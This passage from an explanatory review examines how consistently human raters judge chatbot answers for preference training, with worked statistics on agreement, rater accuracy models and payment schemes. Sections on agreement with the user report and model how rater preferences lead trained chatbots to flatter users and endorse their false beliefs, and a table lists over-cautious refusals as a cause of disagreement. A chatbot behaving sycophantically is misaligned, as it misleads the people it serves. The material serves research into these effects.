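Agreement also looks lower when raters can call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time (uncertainty range 30% to 58%). But with three possible verdicts, people choosing at random might agree only a third of the time.

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six raters judged 120 pairs. The researchers excluded one rater who agreed with the others less than they agreed with one another, and Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining five was 0.47. These five disagreed mostly about whether either answer was better, and much less about which one. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both raters preferred an answer, kappa averaged 0.68.

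### Agreement with oneself

A rater who disagrees with others may have different tastes or may choose inconsistently. Comparing raters' choices with their own earlier ones helps separate these explanations. SciArena's experts judged some pairs again after at least two weeks and made the same choice 94% of the time, while two different experts agreed 82% of the time. If inconsistency were the only source of disagreement, two experts would also have agreed 94% of the time, so about two-thirds of their disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between them. That share would be smaller if some experts remembered their first choice, because they would then appear more consistent than they are.

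*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found much less stability among ordinary users. Participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one that used stored personal information and one that did not. Ten participants returned three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. One would expect stronger preferences to be more stable, but 75 comparisons are too few to establish the difference. The 68% may understate stability, because a change from a slight preference to "about the same" apparently counted as a mismatch.

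Leaving ties aside, a person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time will repeat a choice on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of occasions. Two such people with identical tastes would agree with each other at exactly the same rate. Agreement of about 70% between raters is therefore no evidence by itself that their tastes differ.

Raters' preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset to talk to four chatbots side by side. The participants then ranked the chatbots and scored each from 0 to 100. The rankings and scores put the same chatbot first 68.8% of the time, even though people gave both in the same session. Their general views seemed steadier. 92% agreed that a description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected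 their preferences, though it is easier to endorse one's own general statement than to apply it consistently to every answer.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each of their two datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

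| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear task** | | |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| **Response style** | | |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals** | | |
| Over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
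| **Errors** | | |
| False or defective content | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Another cause was underspecified prompts, which allow more than one reasonable reading. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

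The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because the categories describe how the answers differ, which may not be why the raters chose as they did. If a careless rater had picked at random between the two necklace answers, the resulting disagreement would still have been classified under length. To show that length causes disagreement, we would also need to know how often the answers differ in length when raters agree.

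Raters' written reasons offer a partial check. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify these reasons and found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them. But it counted length and complexity separately, so the result doesn't contradict the largest figures in the table. It also told raters to concentrate on substance, which may have discouraged them from mentioning style.

If format makes raters disagree, making answers look alike should help them agree. SciArena's developers removed bold text, bullet points and similar features from the answers, which may have contributed to the platform's 82% agreement. Its raters were also closely matched experts, so it is impossible to tell how much the uniform format helped.

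### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no stable preference to measure. They base this on two datasets in which the same people scored many items. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

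Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts that the same person had scored differently. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains no repeated prompts. They counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as an inconsistency.

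By this definition, 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater's own rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is normal and not the fault of a few bad raters.

The PRISM figure of 56.4% probably includes cases where people gave different scores to different answers, so it does not mean that the typical person changed their mind on more than half of repeated questions. It is close to the 54.9% that Ghafouri and colleagues found in a much larger pool of 43,933 comparisons, and probably comes from that pool. Their similarity threshold applies to prompts, but PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so a comparison can involve two different answers. Someone who gives one answer 80 and a different answer 40 is expressing a preference,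 which is what PRISM was meant to record. Even among the 136 inconsistent comparisons in the smaller pool, only 65 involved identical answers, and in 44 of these the answers also came from the same model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined those 44 cases by hand. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference to express. All 25 concerned routine exchanges, such as greetings, or factual questions. In another 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot and could reasonably have judged either way. For example, when rating a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person gave it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

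The 44 cases show that people sometimes score identical text very differently, with an average gap of 35 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Some may not be changes of mind over time, because after the opening turn PRISM participants scored pairs of answers from the same model, and two replies to a greeting can easily be identical. The slider also showed no numbers, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that scores bunched at 1, 50 and 100, so imprecise use of the slider may explain part of the gaps.

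The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were score differences in the direction they expected. If these are not counted as inconsistencies, the rate falls from 36% to about 20%.

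On the three equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One of these pairs asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Its two versions had average scores of 80 and 65, so the raters as a group evidently did not find them equivalent. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app provide the best evidence of instability. Their average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

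Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. These results use a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores.

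A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The reported figure of 18.6% seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. In simulations with majority votes of five raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent raters could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones could. Together, these changes come to 18.7% of verdicts.

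A low ratio also may not indicate reliability. Li and colleagues chose prompts from every level of harm, with most in the ambiguous middle. Suppose five prompts on one theme become steadily more dangerous. A strict rater who scores them all 100 has no variance within the theme and looks perfectly consistent. A more lenient rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a much higher ratio, despite making finer distinctions.

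This may be why raters with low ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65). Dropping the half with higher ratios would then change verdicts mainly by removing lenient raters, and nothing in the data shows that the new verdicts would be more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

The ratio depends more on the theme than on the rater. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for only 11%. Raters' age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so background information would do little to help a company screen out inconsistent raters.

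### Preference raters and peer reviewers on one scale

Kappa allows a rough comparison between preference rating and peer review. Assuming that chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters and 0.22 for the conference reviewers in Bao and colleagues' data, who favoured the same paper in 61% of pairs.

| Judges | Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | Accept or reject a paper | 0.33 |
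| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | Accept or reject a paper | 0.34 |
| Individual conference reviewers | Which of two papers is better | 0.22 |
| InstructGPT contractors | Which of two answers is better | 0.45 |
| Experts on research reports | Which of two reports is better | 0.43 |
| *AttuneBench* raters | Which of two answers is better | 0.14 |

The InstructGPT contractors seem to have agreed more than the NeurIPS committees did, even though each committee combined several reviewers' opinions and its members could discuss a paper. The gap is larger between individual contractors and individual reviewers. But OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for ranking answers as its researchers did, while conferences don't select reviewers for agreeing with the program chairs.

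A rater may also be comparing a plainly wrong chatbot answer with a right one, whereas two papers at the same conference are often both competent. Judges agree less when the items are close in quality, as with the NIH applications that had all won funding.

Raters for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could express ties and degrees of preference, so their agreement requires a different comparison. Their quadratic-weighted kappas were 0.27 and 0.39, respectively. Because this statistic behaves much like an intraclass correlation, these values are best compared with the reliability of a single reviewer's score, which was 0.29 at NeurIPS in 2014 and 0.32 in 2021. By this measure, raters and reviewers are about equally reliable. Agreement varies more among rating projects than it does between raters and reviewers in general, so a developer can't assume a standard level of agreement for a new project.

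### Error or legitimate difference

Developers commonly treat disagreement mainly as error. They often take a majority vote, discard pairs that divide raters, or, as HelpSteer2's supplier did, remove people who often disagree with others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real differences in values, but argue that developers should first check whether each rater has a stable preference, since otherwise there is no preference to represent.

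Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *Hidden Consensus* all argue that much disagreement is legitimate. Li and colleagues asked the PluriHarms raters to use their own values, so differences between people were part of the design. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted harm ratings, and they regard the disagreement as systematic. But the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, which leaves most individual disagreement unexplained.

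*Hidden Consensus* gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. *Hidden Consensus* treats this as evidence that choosing a single winner discards valid alternatives.

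The 79% is less informative than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won a majority with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72,

and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The count therefore can't distinguish thoughtful acceptance of several views from indiscriminate approval. The participants' written justifications are better evidence, since some of them give coherent local or cultural reasons for accepting an answer that lost.

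Some disagreements are clearly mistakes. SciArena's developers reviewed 133 votes from the platform's public users and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% defensible but open to dispute, and 9% wrong. The check was small, and only one researcher, from the platform's own team, reviewed each vote.

If developers treat legitimate differences as error, the reward model loses the information that people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on each rater's individual choice. They then trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. This model was better at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

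## What agreement can and cannot show about one rater

An average agreement rate doesn't show which raters are unreliable. The simplest check is to count how often each rater sides with the majority, but that count depends on who the other raters are, since a careful rater in a careless group will often be outvoted. Statisticians have a better method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement across the group, without an answer key. It works when raters make mistakes independently, but if they share a bias, it can rank the worst raters as the most accurate.

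### The Dawid-Skene model

The method comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different findings for the same patient and nobody knows for certain who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their model treats each patient's true answer as an unknown and describes each clinician by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded answer for each possible true answer.

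For a preference pair, the correct label is "first" or "second", so a rater's matrix has two rows. A rater who is right 90% of the time when the first answer is better, but only 70% of the time when the second is, leans towards the first answer. If the order of the answers doesn't affect the raters, one accuracy figure per rater is enough. The model assumes that every pair has a better answer. Where raters legitimately differ in taste, "accuracy" can only mean closeness to the group's shared taste.

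Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to estimate the raters' accuracies and the better answers together, knowing neither in advance. The algorithm starts with provisional answers, often the majority vote, and scores each rater against them. It then uses those scores to work out the likelier answer to each pair, scores the raters again, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

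Suppose the current accuracy estimates are 90% for rater A, 80% for B and 60% for C, and both answers are equally likely to be better at the outset. On one pair, A picks the first answer while B and C pick the second. If the first is better, the probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072. If the second is better, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The first answer therefore has a 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.048) = 60% chance of being better, although it lost the vote two to one. In the next scoring step, this pair counts as 0.6 of a correct choice for A and 0.4 for each of B and C.

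The algorithm can settle on estimates that are only locally optimal, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) points out, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". The model's assumptions matter more here. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two: raters behave the same way throughout, and their errors are independent given the true answer, so if A gets a pair wrong, B should be no more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

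### Recovering accuracy from three raters

With one accuracy figure per rater, the calculation needs no algorithm. Let p be a rater's accuracy and define

e = 2p − 1,

which is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Replacing each p with (1 + e)/2 and simplifying gives

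2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂.

The agreement rate between two raters isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. Agreement of 74% is consistent with raters who are 90% and 80% accurate, but also with one who is perfect and one who is 74% accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two judges, both language models, and supplied the missing information by starting the EM algorithm from 400 human-labelled items.

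A third rater brings the number of agreement rates to three, which matches the number of unknowns. Write c for 2 × agreement − 1. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, build their method on the formula

e_A² = (c_AB × c_AC) / c_BC.

The numerator equals e_A² × e_B × e_C, and dividing by c_BC removes the other two raters. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the values of e are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A and B then agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, so c is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Someone who saw only the agreement rates would calculate

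- e_A² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, an accuracy of 90%;
- e_B² = 0.48 × 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.36, an accuracy of 80%;
- e_C² = 0.16 × 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.04, an accuracy of 60%.

The square root doesn't determine the sign of e, because three raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree at the same rates as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. Bonald and Combes resolve this by assuming that e is positive on average. They also need at least three raters who aren't guessing at random.

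Even under these conditions, the estimates can be imprecise. If all three raters judge the same 1,000 pairs, the standard error of A's estimated accuracy is about 5 percentage points. It is that large because C is nearly guessing and so gives little information about the other raters. If C were as accurate as B, the error would be less than 2 points. If each rater judges only a random tenth of the pairs, any two raters share only 1% of them, so a hundred times as many pairs are needed. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this increase. A project that shows most pairs to a single rater may not have enough overlap to estimate anyone's accuracy.

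### When raters share a bias

In another example, the longer answer is the worse one in 20 of 100 pairs. Raters A and B always choose the longer answer, and C always chooses the better one. A and B agree on every pair, and C agrees with each of them on 80. So c is 1 between A and B, and 0.6 between C and each of them, which gives e_A² = 1 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 and e_C² = 0.6 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.36.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
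|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 80% |

The formula's result is the opposite of the truth. All three raters do better than guessing, so Bonald and Combes's other conditions hold, and only the assumption of independent errors fails. Two raters with independent errors and 80% accuracy would agree on about 68 of the 100 pairs and would both be wrong on about four. A and B agree on all 100 and are both wrong on 20. Independent raters can agree that often only if both are always right or both are always wrong, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. The EM algorithm produces the same error. The majority vote always goes to the longer answer, so A and B are scored as 100% accurate at the first step, and nothing in the data corrects this later.

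Adding more raters who prefer length doesn't help. Each new rater agrees with A and B on every pair and with C on 80, so every group of three that includes C still gives 80% for C.

Adding a second careful rater, D, would at least show an auditor that the errors weren't independent. C and D would agree on every pair, and the three-rater formula would put A's accuracy at 100% when A is compared with B and C, but at 80% when A is compared with C and D. The auditor still wouldn't know whether A and B or C and D were right, because the agreement rates would be the same in either case.

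Real raters have weaker habits than A and B, but a partial bias can also reverse the ranking. Suppose A and B decide separately, and each picks the better answer 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. Over the same mix of pairs, both are 80% accurate. C ignores length and is right 85% of the time. A and B will agree on 76% of pairs, and each will agree with C on 71%. The formula then gives estimated accuracies of 86% for A and B and 79% for C, even though none of the agreement rates looks suspicious.

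Errors can also coincide without any bias, because some pairs are harder than others. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the Dawid-Skene model does not account for difficulty. If three raters each get 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones right, and there are equal numbers of each, their true accuracy is 80% but the formula estimates 84%. This overstates every rater's accuracy equally, so it distorts an audit less than a bias that only some raters have.

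### Evidence that raters share biases

In the best recent experiment on length, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers later returned to 300 pairs they had already judged. The researchers had kept the top-quality document in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version, meant to be longer than the top-quality document by as much as the original had been shorter. The top-quality document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

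If length had helped the better document before and hurt it equally afterwards, it would account for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, or about two-thirds. Yang and colleagues warn against attributing all of this to bias, since the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. The lawyers also weren't simply picking the longer document. That rule would have identified the better document almost every time in the original comparisons, but the lawyers did so 66.9% of the time, and they were no more likely to prefer the better document when the gap in length was large. They resemble the partially biased raters more than the original A and B.

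Clinicians seem to have a similar preference, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and also rated both. Preferred answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1). Clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, although the paper groups them with length as surface features. The clinicians also rarely contradicted their own ratings, choosing the answer they rated less accurate 2.1% of the time and the one they rated more harmful 4.0% of the time.

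Other evidence suggests that the preference for length varies between datasets and is partly justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several data-collection projects in which raters tended to choose the longer answer. But it also cites a study in which two methods of removing length from the reward made the model worse at predicting raters' choices and more than doubled its failures on prompts where length matters. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were on average less than 2% longer than rejected ones (956 characters against 940). Zhang and colleagues also found that raters often disagree about length, so the bias can't be universal, but a group of raters who share it can still distort the estimates.

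A preference for a confident tone is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform where the public compares chatbots. It cautions that longer, more confident answers may beat more cautious ones with equally good information, but it doesn't measure the effect.

Researchers have measured agreement with the user much more closely. A common explanation for chatbots' flattery is that raters reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid. They then took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

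| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The middle column is not a concern, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The last column shows a large preference for misplaced agreement among Chatbot Arena's users, a small one among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, and a slight preference against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say simply that raters reward flattery, and suggest that the differences partly reflect who the raters were and what they were asked to do. An auditor therefore has no standard correction to apply. The same statistical method could be fairly safe with one group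 of raters and misleading with another.

Even a slight shared preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. If raters choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time when the two answers are equally good, the reward model scores it log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher than the other answer. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. A chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the agreeing one 77% of the time afterward. The effect is much smaller on questions where the chatbot almost always corrected the user before training.

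### Working conditions as a possible common cause

Working conditions could also give raters a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's untested hypothesis is that strain from disturbing material, high workloads and insecure contracts makes raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference raters' choices.

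Their arithmetic does show why such an effect would be hard to remove. If raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the probability of a comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. This matches the lean in the training example above.

Correlation between raters does separate damage by reducing the amount of information in the data. Suppose that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and that the correlation between members of the same group is 0.1. The number of independent raters who would supply as much information is

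1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

Strain would violate both of the Dawid-Skene model's assumptions, because a rater's behaviour would change over time and raters' errors would coincide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater would favour unconditional validation more after seeing more disturbing content. They also expect choices to drift during a session, and raters to shift together when a company changes its rules or the mix of content. Only companies that keep records for each rater could check most of these predictions, and they would need to rule out changes in the prompts as the cause.

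### Reward models with a reliability parameter

Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate the quality of the raters along with the quality of the answers. Liu and colleagues describe the usual form in their statistical survey of RLHF. Each rater j has a parameter β_j, and

P(rater j prefers answer 1) = σ(β_j × (r₁ − r₂)).

When one answer has a reward one point higher than the other, the basic model gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers it. That chance is 88% for a rater with β = 2 and 55% for one with β = 0.2. A rater with β = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer. Doubling every β and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale of one or the other.

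Unlike the basic Dawid-Skene model, this form allows for difficulty. It predicts that raters will split on two answers of similar quality and doesn't penalize them for it. Many versions, however, assume that a rater is equally good at everything, so someone who judges poems well and code poorly gets a single intermediate β.

A reliability parameter doesn't solve the problem of shared bias, because the model estimates the rewards and the β values from the same choices. Like the NeurIPS chairs' "objective quality", r includes whatever most of the judges have in common. In the 100-pair example, the model fits the choices best if r measures only length. A and B then always choose the response with the higher reward, so their β grows without limit unless the developer caps it. C chooses the response with the lower reward on 20 pairs. If every pair has a reward gap of one point, C's β is log(0.8/0.2)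 = 1.4, and the model gives C's choices less weight than A's or B's, even though C is the only rater who is always right.

Some developers would also use β to decide who judges the next pair. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send questions to the raters whose answers should be most informative. In this example, such a method could easily favour A and B, leaving even fewer choices by C in the new data.

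### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These rules pay only for agreement that carries information. If they paid for any agreement, raters could earn the full amount by all clicking on the first answer every time.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compare several such rules. The one called correlated agreement looks at how often two people give each combination of answers, subtracts the frequency expected if their answers were unrelated, and adds up the positive differences. For two raters who agree more often than chance, the result is

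observed agreement − chance agreement,

which is the numerator of kappa. Someone who always clicks on the first answer earns nothing, because chance accounts for all of that person's agreement with others. Another rule, peer truth serum, pays more for matching on a rare answer than on a common one. A third, based on determinant mutual information, measures how strongly two people's answers are related on two separate sets of questions and multiplies the results.

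If errors are independent and each answer wins about half the time, correlated agreement pays a pair of raters e₁e₂/2. In the example with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, A would average 0.16 over the two possible partners, B 0.15 and C 0.07. The payments therefore rank the raters correctly, but a rater who deliberately picked the worse answer 90% of the time would earn as much as A, because reliably wrong choices are just as informative as reliably right ones.

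Raters also earn a reward for sharing a rule, whether or not the rule is good. In the length example, A and B would each earn 0.5 when paired with each other and 0.3 when paired with C, for an average of 0.4, while C would average 0.3. The other two payment rules would also pay C least. The Dawid-Skene model only gives a wrong estimate of C's accuracy, but a payment rule gives C a reason to change. C could raise their average payment from 0.3 to 0.5 by always choosing the longer answer, and the project would then lose its only accurate rater.

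Wang and colleagues prove that these peer-prediction rules rank people by the quality of their information, given enough questions and participants, but the proof assumes that people's answers are related only through the truth. They say it is often impossible to know how far this holds in practice, so they tested the rules on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged the predictions of the people with the best peer-prediction scores, usually the top tenth. These averages were consistently more accurate than the predictions from four standard methods that also used no past results.

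That is good evidence that agreement can identify skilled people, at least in forecasting. In the datasets with yes-or-no questions, the majority answered 58% to 96% of the questions correctly. But the majority is right on 80% of pairs in the length example, so a mostly correct majority doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Wang and colleagues could tell that the rules had picked good forecasters because they knew how the questions had turned out.

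## Checking raters with known answers and repeated questions

Agreement statistics depend on which pairs a project's raters share. A company can learn more by deciding what each rater sees. It can have an expert judge some of the same pairs, show the rater a pair again, or mix in golden questions, which have known answers. It gets results in days and doesn't have to wait for an outcome measure. These checks are good at catching raters who guess, but much worse at catching raters who apply a bad rule consistently.

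### Expert inspection

How many choices an expert has to inspect can be worked out from the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues in which a rater treats some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Let η be the share of pairs the rater treats carefully. Coin flips match the expert's choice half the time and careful choices match it (1 + c)/2 of the time, so

agreement with the expert = η(1 + c)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + cη)/2.

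The number c measures how clear the pairs are and how similar the expert's and rater's tastes are. It is the average over all pairs of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater picks the first answer and q is the probability that the expert does. If the two share a favourite in every pair and each picks it 77% of the time, c is about 0.3. Close pairs bring c nearer to zero, and pairs on which the two have opposite tastes lower it further.

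Suppose a company wants to tell a rater who is always careful (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of pairs (η = 0.8), and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. With c = 0.3, the two raters agree with the expert on 65% and 62% of pairs. If a₁ and a₀ are the two agreement rates, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail. This gives [1.645 × (0.485 + 0.477) / 0.03]², or about 2,800 pairs for each rater. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to c = 0.45 if all of them were fully careful. Even then the expert would have to inspect about 1,100 pairs.

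Liu, Wang and colleagues give a lower figure, 100 to 500 pairs per rater, for three of the four datasets they examined. This is a best case because it assumes that the inspector knows exactly how likely careful people are to pick each answer, and so can give more weight to the clear pairs. The researchers had to estimate these probabilities from reward models or rating scores, and the scores in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. On the fourth dataset, Skywork's, far fewer pairs would be enough because most have an obvious winner.

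Even a few hundred expert inspections would be too many for a rater who makes 1,000 choices a week. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company able to afford them could hire the experts as raters instead, but would then need some way to check the experts. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging workers in layers below a supervisor, so that the supervisor's workload stays bounded however many workers join. That makes the checking affordable, but a biased supervisor could pass the bias down through every layer.

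More inspections also can't distinguish carelessness from a difference in taste, because the agreement rate depends only on the product of c and η. A rater with a c of 0.3 who guesses on a fifth of pairs would agree with the expert 62% of the time, and so would a fully careful rater whose tastes differ slightly more from the expert's, giving a c of 0.24. Unless the company knows c for each rater, it may mistake a difference in taste for carelessness and punish it.

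### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend a self-consistency check instead. Someone who guesses will repeat the first choice half the time. A careful rater will repeat it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures honest wavering. It is 0 for a person who never wavers and 1 for a person whose second choice is unrelated to the first. Overall,

agreement with oneself = (1 + η(1 − δ))/2.

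With δ = 0.1, the rater who is always careful repeats 95% of choices, and the one who guesses on a fifth of pairs repeats 86%. The formula above gives about 110 pairs, compared with 2,800 for the expert. The company pays for 110 extra choices by an ordinary rater, whose tastes don't need to match anyone else's.

That saving depends on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues set it at 0.02 in most of their calculations of how well pay schemes perform, and try values up to 0.20. SciArena's experts repeated 94% of their choices, which implies a δ of 0.12 if they were fully attentive. But the ChatGPT users who judged answers to their own queries repeated only 68%, which implies 0.64. At that level, the two raters in the example would repeat 68% and 64% of their choices, and the company would need about 1,900 repeated pairs. Repeating pairs with a fairly clear winner should help, since people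 probably waver most over close ones.

The company also has to know δ to interpret the result. A rater who repeats 90% of choices could be guessing on a fifth of pairs and answering consistently on the rest, or could be fully careful with a δ of 0.2. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to give the same repeated pairs to people it already trusts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and did not ask real raters to judge pairs twice. They simulated each setting 10,000 times and found that repetition usually beat even the best case for expert inspection. Their model also assumes that a rater who is careless the first time a pair is shown is careless the second time. If attention on the two showings is independent, η in the formula becomes η², and a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs repeats only 79% of choices. Catching that rater then takes fewer pairs,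 about 40, but a company using the original formula would conclude that the rater was careful only 64% of the time, rather than 80%.

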